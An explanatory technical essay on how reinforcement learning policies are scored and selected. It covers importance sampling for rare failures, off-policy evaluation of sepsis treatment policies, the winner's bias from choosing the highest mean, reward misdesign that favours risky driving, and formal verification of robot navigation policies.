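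The tester must also be able to choose the start states and know how often each occurs in ordinary use. The method helps only if some starts are riskier than others. If the robot crashes because of a random sensor fault halfway across the room, all starts are about equally risky. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their result if they find at least several failures, so that the combined test never needs more than about twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

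In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea mainly to collecting training data. They use a learned risk score to choose difficult terrain for a four-legged robot and awkward pushes for a robot arm. They learn the score from failures of the policy they are improving, not of weaker versions, so this policy has to fail often enough to provide examples. They draw a fixed share ε of the scenarios uniformly. If all scenarios are equally common in ordinary use, this keeps each scenario's weight below 1/ε and limits jumps like the one in the example above. Weights can still grow very large when the method chooses a disturbance at every step, because the weights of the steps multiply.

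*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to certify a failure probability for a whole set of start states. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to language models, where the rare event is a harmful answer among the possible answers to a single prompt. According to the paper, the estimate can collapse if the sampling neglects some kinds of failure, even if it produces many others.

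### Scoring from records when nobody can run the policy

A hospital cannot test hundreds of treatment policies on patients to see which has the highest mean return. In off-policy evaluation, researchers instead estimate how a policy would have done from records of what doctors did. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how unreliable these estimates can be for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The only reward comes at the end, positive if the patient survives and negative otherwise.

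The basic method is again importance sampling, applied to actions this time. Each patient's outcome gets the weight

w = product over all decisions of (probability that the policy takes the doctor's action) / (probability that doctors take it)

If the policy always recommends a single action, one disagreement with the doctor makes a patient's weight zero. Suppose the policy and the doctor agree on 70% of decisions, independently each time. A patient with four decisions then has a 24% chance of counting toward the score, and a patient with 13 decisions has a 1% chance. The score therefore depends on few patients, most of them with short stays.

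In the records Gottesman and colleagues used, an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour intervals on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

One of the estimators gave a higher score to a policy of never giving either treatment than to the doctors, the learned policy or a random policy. Only patients who had received no treatment counted towards that policy's score, and they were less ill to begin with. An engineer who kept the policy with the highest score would have kept the one that leaves severely ill people untreated. The error came from a bias in the records, so adding more patients of the same kind would not remove it.

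In a related flaw, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm therefore had evidence of bad outcomes after aggressive treatment and almost none about minimal treatment, and it selected minimal treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) gives the same explanation for a policy that advised less aggressive treatment in severe cases.

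### How researchers chose the AI Clinician from 500 candidates

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues selected their sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, from 500 candidates. For each candidate, they sorted patients' measurements into 750 groups, treated each group as a state of health, and computed the treatment with the best expected outcome in each state. They used a different grouping each time, computed the policy from 80% of the patients from one Boston hospital, and scored it on the other 20%.

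The groupings play the same role as random seeds. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a simpler version with 100 groups, changing only the random starting point of the grouping, the new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. When candidates differ this much, the selection rule strongly affects which treatments patients would receive.

The AI Clinician's developers resampled the test patients many times to compute a 95% lower bound on each candidate's estimated mean, and kept the candidate with the highest bound. This penalises a policy whose score depends on a handful of patients. But resampling can only repeat what is in the records. If no doctor in those records followed a harmful recommendation, the harm is missing from every resample and the lower bound stays high.

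The developers reduced this problem in two ways. They excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the training data, and they scored a softened version of each policy that took the recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. Softening gives every patient a nonzero weight, though usually a tiny one if the doctors departed from the recommended action more than a few times. The developers then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from other hospitals, where its estimated value was 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

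They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This is weak evidence for the recommendations, because Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the patients whose doses are far from almost any modest recommendation tend to be the sickest.

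Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs beat the doctors' policy in most of the repeated estimates. They argued that the same distortion could account for the AI Clinician's high score.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, but pointed out that their own policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do, whereas a bias towards untreated patients should have pushed it towards giving less. On rarely tried treatments, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the clinicians had taken the recommended action. They added that the system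 was far from ready for clinical use.

The point about vasopressors is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician scored well by withholding drugs. The figure of 513 is less reassuring. In the other 237 states, at most one clinician in 20 did what the policy advises, and because the figure counts states rather than patients, we can't tell from it whether those states include the sickest people. It also covers only single decisions, while a score built from whole treatment histories requires clinicians to have agreed with the policy repeatedly.

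The dispute was narrower than its tone suggests. Three of the AI Clinician's developers also co-wrote the work by Gottesman and colleagues, which recommends limiting policies to actions that doctors have often taken and checking how many patients a score depends on. Members of both teams later co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019).

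### Equal accuracy, unequal shortlists

Scores computed from records are unreliable, so engineers often use them only to draw up a shortlist of policies to test on real users. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023) show in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* that the usual measures of accuracy can fail to reveal a danger at this stage. In their toy example, estimators X and Y score the same set of policies. X underestimates some of the good policies, while Y overestimates some of the bad ones.

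Estimators X and Y have the same mean squared error (11.3) and the same rank correlation with the true ordering (0.413). Both rank the truly best policy first, so each has zero regret, meaning that no value is lost by following the top recommendation. But Y's top three policies include worse ones than X's top three, and testing them exposes users to those worse policies.

To capture the difference, Kiyohara and colleagues borrow a measure from finance, the Sharpe ratio. For a shortlist of k policies, it is

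SharpeRatio@k = (value of the best policy on the shortlist − value of the existing policy) / (standard deviation of the values on the shortlist)

X and Y have the same numerator, but Y has a larger denominator and so a lower ratio. In 70 trials on seven simulated tasks, the best estimator according to the ratio for shortlists of five differed from the best according to rank correlation 36 times, squared error 42 times and regret 59 times.

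The ratio does not always favor the more cautious estimator. In another of their examples, the existing policy is already very good, and an estimator that picks policies at random scores higher than one that consistently underestimates them, because random picks are more likely to include an improvement. If the engineer deploys the top policy without testing a shortlist, X and Y lead to the same choice, so neither is riskier.

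The denominator measures risk as how much the shortlisted policies' average values differ from each other, so it doesn't capture rare failures within a policy. Three robots that all average 0.9 would have a standard deviation of zero whether they each crash once in 1,000 episodes or never crash.

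## Taking the highest mean and why it can favour a risky policy

After scoring every candidate, the engineer keeps the one with the highest mean return. That mean is usually higher than the policy's true expected return, because the policy that ranks first tends to have been lucky in its evaluation episodes as well as good at the task.

*Optimizer's curse*, a page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, quotes an example by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are all worth zero, and each gets an independent estimate, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

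Clary and colleagues, who plotted the wide score distributions of Atari agents, apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, drawing on David Jensen and Paul Cohen. In 2000, Jensen and Cohen described a "multiple comparison procedure" as any process that generates several items, estimates a score for each and selects the highest. Selecting by mean return is such a procedure, and because a mean over a few episodes is noisy, the highest one tends to overestimate that policy's true mean return. This bias grows with the number of candidates and the variability of their returns, and shrinks with more episodes.

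The table shows the average amount by which the winning score exceeds the winner's true expected return for the wheeled robot, whose returns have a standard deviation of 0.2 between episodes. The calculation assumes that all the candidates are equally good and that the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal.

| Candidates | 5 episodes each | 20 episodes each | 100 episodes each |
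|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

For hyperparameter settings h, Patterson and colleagues write the bias as

E[max over h of the estimated mean] ≥ max over h of the true mean

A researcher who tests 1,000 identical settings instead of two will therefore report a better result without having improved anything.

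Real candidates differ in expected return, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose again that expected returns have a standard deviation of 0.05 across the pool. With 1,000 candidates and five episodes each, the winning score will be about 0.33 above the pool's average. About 0.08 of that comes from a better policy, and this is the engineer's gain over picking at random. The other 0.25 is luck, so the score overstates the policy's expected return by about three times the gain.

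Comparing checkpoints from a single run one at a time has the same effect. Suppose the robot has stopped improving and the software evaluates it another 100 times, each time on fresh start positions. Luck alone will produce about five record scores, counting the first, and the software will save a "new best" policy each time. Simmons and colleagues chose their 50 evaluation seeds to avoid mistaking luck for improvement between neighbouring checkpoints. But a rule that saves the best policy compares each checkpoint with the best of all earlier ones, so the chance of at least one false record grows over the run.

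### How large the inflation can get

The table relies on normal errors. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved limits that hold for errors of any shape. If V is the sum of the error variances of all M scores, the winning score exceeds the best candidate's true value by at most c × √V on average. The constant c depends on how the errors are related:

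| Errors in the scores | c |
|---|---|
| Related in any way | √((M − 1)/M) |
| No two negatively correlated | (M − 1)/M |
| Independent | √((M − 1)/(2M)) |

The first constant was already known, and the other two are new. For three robots with five separate episodes each, the limit for independent errors is 0.089, a little above the 0.076 that normal errors would give. For 1,000 robots it is 2.0, twice the highest return possible in the maze task, so the limit is of little use for large pools.

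Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the inflation when choosing among language-model configurations and image or data classifiers. In one case, they chose among eight configurations using 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, the winner's score was 18.9 percentage points above the best configuration's true accuracy. When all eight answered the same 64, the gap was 3.1 points. Across all their cases, sharing the questions reduced the inflation by a median factor of 4.9.

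An engineer shouldn't expect that much from giving every robot the same start positions. In the shared design, each configuration answered eight times as many questions, which alone would reduce the error. That comparison was limited by the number of questions, whereas robot tests are usually limited by running time. With a fixed number of episodes, shared starts help only to the extent that an easy start raises every candidate's return.

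### Winners measured a second time

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the code of reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions whose trained policies earned the most reward. Each search screened about 230 candidate programs with short training runs and moved the promising ones on to longer runs. The last five programs each got three full training runs, with 20 or 30 evaluation episodes per trained policy, and the one with the highest score in this round won.

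Li and colleagues later trained and evaluated the winning programs again on nine tasks. Seven scored lower than at selection, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a normalised scale, and two scored higher. The researchers attribute the drops to selection bias and report the new scores instead.

Nine coin tosses would give seven or more heads about 9% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence, though the drops go in the direction the theory predicts. Their small size is unsurprising, because the recorded score was the best of only five finalists. Both rounds also seem to have used the same three seed numbers, so some of the original luck may have carried over. Since the search selected training programs, a drop can reflect worse luck in training as well as in evaluation.

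The highest-scoring candidates do not always score lower when retested. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) searched for extra reward terms that help an agent learn, using three seeds per task, then tested three finalists from each of two search methods on ten fresh seeds per task. All three finalists from CMA-ES, an optimiser that keeps sampling near its best candidates, scored 0.096 to 0.179 lower than they had during the search. All three from random search scored 0.022 to 0.108 higher. Selection bias would explain the drops but not the rises, and the paper names the change of seeds as a competing explanation. During the search, the best CMA-ES candidate led the best random-search candidate by 0.707 to 0.610. On the fresh seeds, the random-search winner led by 0.632 to 0.596.

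Drops can be larger when the test is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, warns against choosing checkpoints on 36 test samples, where the margin of error was about ±16 points. The agent it describes had headline results that shrank by 7 to 11 points when the developers measured them properly.

The best checkpoint's high score can reflect a better policy as well as luck. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), also about language models, keeping each run's best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training raised the baseline methods' scores by about two points. Some of that gain may come from keeping a policy that later got worse, but measuring how much would require fresh tests of the chosen checkpoints.

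### When erratic policies have the advantage

Luck inflates the winner's score, and it can also favour one kind of policy if some candidates have more variable returns than others. Clary and colleagues point out that the highest score will then often belong to the most variable candidate, even if another has a higher expected return.

Suppose 50 steady robots and 50 erratic ones have the same expected return, but their returns vary between episodes with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.3. If each robot is scored by its mean return over five episodes, the highest score will be about 0.05 too high among the steady robots and about 0.30 too high among the erratic ones. An erratic robot will therefore have the highest mean practically every time, whereas a random pick would choose one half the time.

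Erratic robots win here because their returns vary upwards as well as downwards. A robot that is steady except for an occasional crash also has a large variance, but its score can't rise above what it earns in an ordinary episode, so it needs some other advantage to rank first. In the MountainCar task of Li and colleagues, where an underpowered car must get out of a valley, each training run of the winning program ended with a return of either about −130 or −200, which is complete failure. Eight of ten runs succeeded, for a mean of −144.9. At that success rate, three runs would all succeed about half the time, and the program would then appear to earn about −130. An earlier group of three included two failures and had a mean of −178.6.

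### A policy that usually earns 103 and sometimes loses 1,000

Failures much rarer than one in five make the overestimate more common. Suppose a safe policy returns 100 in every episode. A risky policy returns 103 in most episodes but −1,000 with probability 0.005, or about once in 200 episodes. Its expected return is

0.995 × 103 + 0.005 × (−1,000) ≈ 97.5

The safe policy is therefore better even for somebody who cares only about the average.

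An evaluation of 20 episodes will usually rank them the other way round. The risky policy has a 90% chance of completing all 20 without a failure, which gives it a mean of exactly 103. If it fails once, its mean drops to about 48. The mean is unbiased because the common small overestimates and the rare large underestimates balance over many evaluations. But the engineer runs only one evaluation per policy and will most likely overestimate the risky one. This is typical of left-skewed returns, which have a long tail of bad outcomes, when those outcomes are rare compared with the length of the evaluation.

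If the risky policy fails in k of n episodes, its mean return is 103 − 1,103k/n. This is higher than the safe policy's mean if k is less than 3n/1,103.

| Episodes per policy | Most failures that leave the risky policy ahead | Chance that the risky policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 367 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 368 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 13 | below 0.01 |

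Running more episodes reduces the chance of choosing the wrong policy in the long run, but not steadily. Going from 367 to 368 episodes nearly triples that chance, because the risky policy's ordinary gains become just large enough to outweigh one failure. At 1,000 episodes, the risky policy can fail twice during evaluation and still have the higher mean.

If the engineer had tossed a coin between the two policies, the kept policy would have an expected return of 98.7 on average. Choosing by the mean over 20 episodes lowers this to 97.7, because it raises the chance of keeping the risky policy from 50% to 90%. This increase is an instance of the stronger claim that choosing the highest mean favours risk.

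Now suppose the pool contains the safe policy and ten risky ones whose failures are independent. At 100 episodes each, the chance that at least one risky policy beats the safe one is above 0.999. At 1,000 episodes, it is still about 0.73, because only one of the ten has to be lucky.

A random pick from these eleven policies would be risky 91% of the time, so selecting by mean return over 1,000 episodes makes a bad choice less likely than chance would. The 0.73 therefore does not by itself show that selection favours risk. If the pool had ten safe policies and ten risky ones, a random pick would be risky half the time, but selection would still pick a risky policy with probability 0.73. The added safe policies also score exactly 100, so they don't change how often a risky policy has the highest mean.

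The ten chances are separate only if the failures are independent. If all ten policies crash from the same awkward start positions, and the engineer tests every candidate on the same starts, the ten do well or badly together. The chance that a risky policy wins at 1,000 episodes then falls back to 0.12. Shared starts would not lower the chance like this if each policy failed from different positions.

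### Losses that go unseen and losses priced too low

The risky policy's expected return is lower only because a failure counts as −1,000. If a failure counted as −100, the risky policy's expected return would be 102.0, higher than the other policy's, and running more episodes would only confirm the choice. The table gives the chance that the risky policy wins for three values of the loss.

| Return of a failed episode | Expected return of the risky policy | 20 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
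|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 102.0 | 0.90 | 0.91 | above 0.999 |
| −1,000 | 97.5 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| −10,000 | 52.5 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

These results all follow from one fraction. Let g be the risky policy's advantage in an ordinary episode and D the drop in its return when it fails. It has the higher expected return if

p < g/D

and it wins the evaluation if

k/n < g/D

The fraction g/D is a break-even failure rate. With a loss of −1,000, it is 3/1,103, or one failure in 368 episodes. With a loss of −100, it is 3/203, or one in 68.

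In the first case, a policy that fails once in 200 episodes has a lower expected return than the safer policy, and it gets the higher mean only because the evaluation recorded too few failures. In the second, the risky policy has the higher expected return even at its true failure rate. Choosing it is right if a failure is a dropped parcel and the penalty roughly matches the harm, but if a failure is a collision with a person, the designer has set the penalty far too low.

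Mistakes like this in setting rewards are common in published work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared a self-driving car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven gave the car that crashed the higher return.

The same work then calculated each reward function's break-even crash rate, at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

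return when parked = q × (return of a successful drive) + (1 − q) × (return of a crash)

Here q is the probability that a drive succeeds. None of the nine required a policy to drive more safely than drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 are estimated to drive. The strictest would accept a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. Many of the projects also judged their trained policies by measures other than return, so the calculation shows how much crashing the rewards would allow, not how the cars drove. It still matters when selecting by mean return, because a policy that crashed that often could have the highest mean however many episodes it had driven.

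A more recent example is the reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). A car gets 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, besides smaller rewards along the way. Suppose one policy hits a pedestrian in 1% of drives and arrives in the rest, while another never hits anybody but runs out of time in 2% of drives and gets no final reward for them. Their final rewards average 24.6 and 24.5, so the policy that hits pedestrians scores higher. The paper's approach to controlling rare risks doesn't rely on these rewards alone, but an engineer who reused the reward as a selection score would be relying on them alone.

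An obvious answer is to penalize crashes more heavily. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* discusses the objection that a large penalty early in training can teach a car never to move, and suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves. The objection matters less for selection, because the engineer can score finished policies with a stricter reward than the one used to train them.

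However, a stricter score can only choose among the policies that training has produced. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an agent has to avoid pillars, but it loses only 0.2 points for each step it touches one, so passing straight through reduces its return very little. The researchers raised the penalty to 5 and then to 10 and trained ten seeds with each. The agents' distance from the pillars improved only partially and unreliably. A different reward term, based on a potential field around the pillars, produced a safety margin in every seed. The researchers tried only two larger penalties and do not rule out that an even larger one would work.

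Someone who thinks that no amount of time saved can justify an injury should set a separate limit on injuries instead of averaging them with time. But people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to the shops, and a limit of exactly zero would rule out using most robots. Many tasks therefore require deciding how small an injury rate is acceptable.

### When the highest mean stops favouring risk

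Selection favours the risky policy in this example only because that policy earns 3 extra points in ordinary episodes. If it also returned 100 in those episodes, it would tie with the safe policy whenever it had no failures during evaluation. If a coin flip settled ties, an engineer running 20 episodes would keep the risky policy 45% of the time, slightly less often than by choosing at random, so selection would not favour it but would still fail to screen it out.

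Ordinary variation between episodes also reduces the risky policy's advantage. If both policies' returns have a standard deviation of 20, apart from the failures, a lead of 3 points is hard to see in 20 episodes, and the risky policy has the higher mean about 62% of the time instead of 90%.

If the habits that cause failures also slow the robot down, choosing the highest mean works against risky policies. A risky policy that returned 99 in an ordinary episode would have a lower mean than the safe policy however many test episodes were run, whether or not a serious crash occurred in them.

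Frequent failures are easy to detect. A policy that fails in one episode out of five has only a 1% chance of completing 20 without failing. Very large penalties can also rule out policies that fail more rarely, but only when the evaluation is long enough to include some of their failures.

The expected harm from selecting a policy is greatest when its failures are neither frequent nor extremely rare. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes is almost certain to pass a short test but will do little harm afterwards, while one that fails constantly would do a great deal of harm but is hardly ever selected. If a single failure is enough to lose the evaluation, the expected harm is proportional to p(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure per episode and n is the number of evaluation episodes. This is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), so for an evaluation of 20 episodes the worst policy fails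 about once in 21. It is selected over the safe policy only 38% of the time, but it fails so often in service that the expected number of failures is about four times that of the policy that fails once in 200.

### What fresh episodes for the winner repair

The standard remedy for an inflated score is to measure the winner again. For hyperparameters, Patterson and colleagues call this a two-stage approach. Researchers choose a setting in the first stage, then train agents with it again on new seeds in the second. For a single trained policy, the second stage is to run the policy on new episodes without retraining it.

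The second stage does not change which setting was chosen. Patterson and colleagues note that if the first stage picked the wrong setting, the new runs will measure it very precisely, and the narrow confidence interval may give a false impression of certainty. They propose resampling the first-stage results many times and repeating the selection on each resample, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance. But each repetition still takes the maximum of noisy means, so averaging the winning scores does not remove the bias.

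A better first stage makes the wrong choice less likely. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* chose one setting by its average score over six tasks, and compared this with tuning each task separately. It measured how much performance each method lost relative to the best setting that method could have chosen. With ten or fewer seeds, separate tuning lost several times as much. Pooling the tasks averages out more of the noise, but it makes every task use the same setting, and on some tasks that setting did much worse than one tuned for the task alone.

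Re-evaluating the selected policy on fresh episodes removes the selection bias, but it can still miss rare failures. Suppose the risky policy was selected after scoring 103 on 20 episodes, and the engineer runs 20 more. The fresh mean would average 97.5 over many repetitions, but each repetition has a 90% chance of giving 103 again. The engineer may then take the agreement as proof that the first score was sound. Even with 100 fresh episodes, the chance of seeing no failures is 61%.

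About 600 fresh episodes would give a 95% chance of at least one failure. That is feasible for one policy in a simulator, but running 600 episodes for each of the robot's 5,000 candidates would take three million episodes. Scoring by the worst results instead of the mean can change the choice, as it did for the step size of a pole-balancing agent in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. However, even that score cannot reflect a crash that did not happen during the evaluation.

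Suppose the winner crashes once in its 100 fresh episodes, lowering its mean to 92, and the engineer moves on to the runner-up. If that policy is risky too, it has a 61% chance of passing. An engineer who works down the list until a policy passes is selecting on luck again, and the passing score is a new selection score. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* notes this about its own second test, which also decided the winner among the three finalists. An unbiased score for the final choice requires another set of episodes not used in any decision.

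Running more evaluation episodes does not correct a crash penalty that is too small. If the reward counts a crash as −100, retesting the risky policy over 10,000 episodes will produce about 50 crashes and a mean return of about 102. The risky policy will still rank above the safe one, and an engineer who looks only at the means will deploy it even though the retest recorded the crashes.

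## Testing the selected policy for rare failures

Fresh episodes reveal a rare failure only if it happens to occur in one of them. An engineer can also examine the policy directly, using formal verification. After training, a policy is a fixed formula that turns sensor readings into a score for each action. Formal verification analyzes that formula and either proves that the policy obeys a stated rule for every input in a set or fails to find a proof, often returning an input that breaks the rule.

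Verification can find failures that thousands of episodes would miss. But a rule violation shows only that a bad input or state exists, not how often the policy would encounter it, if ever.

### How a verifier looks for a failure

Suppose that near an obstacle, the wheeled robot's two scores depend on the reading x of its front sensor, in metres:

forward score = 2x

turning score = 2x + 0.1

The rule requires the robot to turn whenever x is between 0 and 0.2. The verifier searches that range for an exception, an x where the forward score, 2x, is at least the turning score, 2x + 0.1. No number satisfies this, so the rule holds for every reading in the range, including those no tester would think to try. If the turning score were a constant 0.3 instead, the forward score would be at least as high from x = 0.15 upwards, and the verifier would return a counterexample such as x = 0.18.

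Real networks are harder to check because their formula changes from one region of inputs to another. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear formula like the ones above. But a network with only 32 such units has up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, on-off patterns. Solvers can usually rule out most of them in bulk. In the worst case, the time they need grows exponentially with the size of the network (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*).

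A faster method computes a range for each score instead of searching for an exception. As x goes from 0 to 0.2 in the first example, the forward score ranges from 0 to 0.4 and the turning score from 0.1 to 0.5. The turning score is always higher by 0.1, but because the ranges overlap, the method cannot rule out that the robot drives forward. It treats the scores as independent, although both depend on the same x, and so includes combinations that cannot occur, which is called over-approximation.

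Splitting the range of x into five equal pieces solves the problem here. In the first piece, the forward score is at most 0.08 and the turning score is at least 0.1, and the other four pieces have the same gap. Finer splitting takes more time, and can take far too long for large networks. With over-approximation, a proof of safety is still valid, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm unless it comes with a concrete input that makes the policy fail.

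Marzari and colleagues also distinguish step-wise from multi-step verification. Step-wise verification checks a single decision, as in the example. It needs no model of the room, but it doesn't show whether the robot would ever face that decision. Multi-step verification computes all the states the policy could reach from the start states, so a genuine violation is a failure that can happen from some start state. This requires equations for how the surroundings respond to each action, and the over-approximation usually gets worse with every step.

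Neither kind gives a failure probability, because that depends on how often each input or start state occurs in deployment. Marzari and colleagues list the probability of rare events over long episodes as an open problem in the field.

### 780 navigation policies with high success rates

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used verification to choose among a large pool of trained policies. Their robot, a Turtlebot 3, must reach a target without a map of the arena. Its inputs are the distances to obstacles along seven laser beams spaced 30° apart, and the direction and distance of the target. At each step, it moves forward 5 cm or turns 30° to the left or right. It receives a reward for progress towards the target, minus 0.001 per step, and a final +1 for arriving or −1 for a collision.

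The researchers trained policies with three algorithms: DDQN, which learns how valuable each action is, Reinforce, which adjusts the policy directly, and PPO, which combines the two approaches. They took five checkpoints from each of 52 seeds per algorithm, which gave 260 policies per algorithm and 780 in total. Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% during training, so there was little reason to prefer one over another on that measure.

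They then checked six rules. Three forbid the robot from driving into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right when it could turn away instead. The other three forbid endless loops, in which the robot alternates between left and right turns or keeps turning in full circles in one direction. The policies are deterministic, so a robot that returns to the same readings will repeat the same actions forever. Each turn rotates the robot by the angle between two neighboring beams, which shifts the readings by one beam. This let the researchers state the loop rules without a map.

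The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm broke each rule.

| Rule broken | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle slightly left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle slightly right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one collision rule | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating left and right turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
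| Full circles to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circles to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 broke a collision rule and 778 broke at least one of the six rules. The numbers for full circles are minimums, because about 29% of those checks reached the 12-hour time limit. The collision checks usually finished within seconds.

These results don't show how often the flawed policies crash, because the verifier gives the same result for a rare flaw as for a common one. The collision rules cover every combination of readings in which one beam detects a close obstacle and the robot has room to turn, and some of those combinations may hardly ever occur in an arena. But a success rate of 96% allows a failure in one episode out of 25, so some of the flaws may not be rare.

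Amir and colleagues also ran experiments on a physical robot, where policies the verifier had flagged showed the unwanted behaviour. The counterexamples were therefore not just artefacts of how the researchers had written the rules.

Some policies lost a good property during training. For the two full-circle rules, the researchers looked for seeds where one checkpoint obeyed the rule and a later one broke it. Out of 52 seeds per algorithm, they found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. Replacing a checkpoint with a later one that has a slightly higher mean return can therefore introduce a flaw. The reliability of Uesato and colleagues' humanoids also rose and fell during training.

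A gradient attack is an alternative to verification that needs less computation. It starts from some input and repeatedly changes it to bring the network closer to breaking the rule. In the collision checks, the attacks found 1,421 violations and the verifier found 2,126. Because the attacks missed a third of the violations, an attack that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

Only two policies satisfied all six rules, both trained with PPO. To choose between them, the researchers measured how close an obstacle could be before each policy would no longer move the robot forward. One policy required twice as much distance as the other, which could lead to longer routes or even keep the robot from reaching a target close to an obstacle.

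Picking the two policies out of 780 that pass does not cause the selection bias that picking the highest mean does. A proof does not depend on chance, so it is just as valid after 780 attempts as after one. But it covers only the written rules, and a policy that obeys all six may still fail in another way.

### Five winners without a collision in 100 trials

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) selected policies in a way closer to usual practice. They trained more than 250 agents with PPO on each of two navigation tasks, changing only the seed, and examined the five best on each. In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent with four distance sensors has to reach a target on one of five small maps. It earns 5 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision, and either ends the episode.

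None of the five best Particle World agents collided in 100 random trials, but for each of them the verifier found inputs at which the agent would move into a wall. Corsi and colleagues report that none of the hundreds of trained agents they analysed was safe for every possible input.

The researchers later measured how often the same five agents collided, as a baseline for testing a shield, a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces unsafe ones. The table gives the results without the shield, ordered by success rate.

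| Seed | Success rate | Collisions in the first trials | Collision rate measured later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 97.3% | 0 | 0.21% |
| 12 | 95.6% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 251 | 95.3% | 0 | 0.41% |
| 258 | 94.2% | 0 | 0.62% |
| 239 | 91.3% | 0 | 0.27% |

Corsi and colleagues do not say whether the later rates are percentages of episodes or of steps. Percentages of steps would be hard to reconcile with the first trials. Even if an episode lasted only ten steps, the chance that all five agents would complete 100 trials each without a collision would be about one in 100 million, compared with 16% if the rates are per episode. The results for the shield might still suggest steps, because they include the share of individual actions it replaced.

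The per-episode reading is therefore more plausible, if the agents acted the same way in both measurements. On that reading, each agent had a 54% to 81% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. At 200 crossings a day, the wheeled robot would collide about every two or three days at the lowest collision rate and more than once a day at the highest.

The later collisions show that all five agents fail in practice, but not necessarily at the inputs the verifier found. The verifier allowed any combination of sensor readings and positions, including some that don't exist on any of the five maps.

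Verification can also miss dangers. Corsi and colleagues point out that in the second task, which uses laser beams like the Turtlebot's, an obstacle can stand between two beams, where the agent cannot detect it. An agent could obey every rule about its sensor readings and still hit that obstacle.

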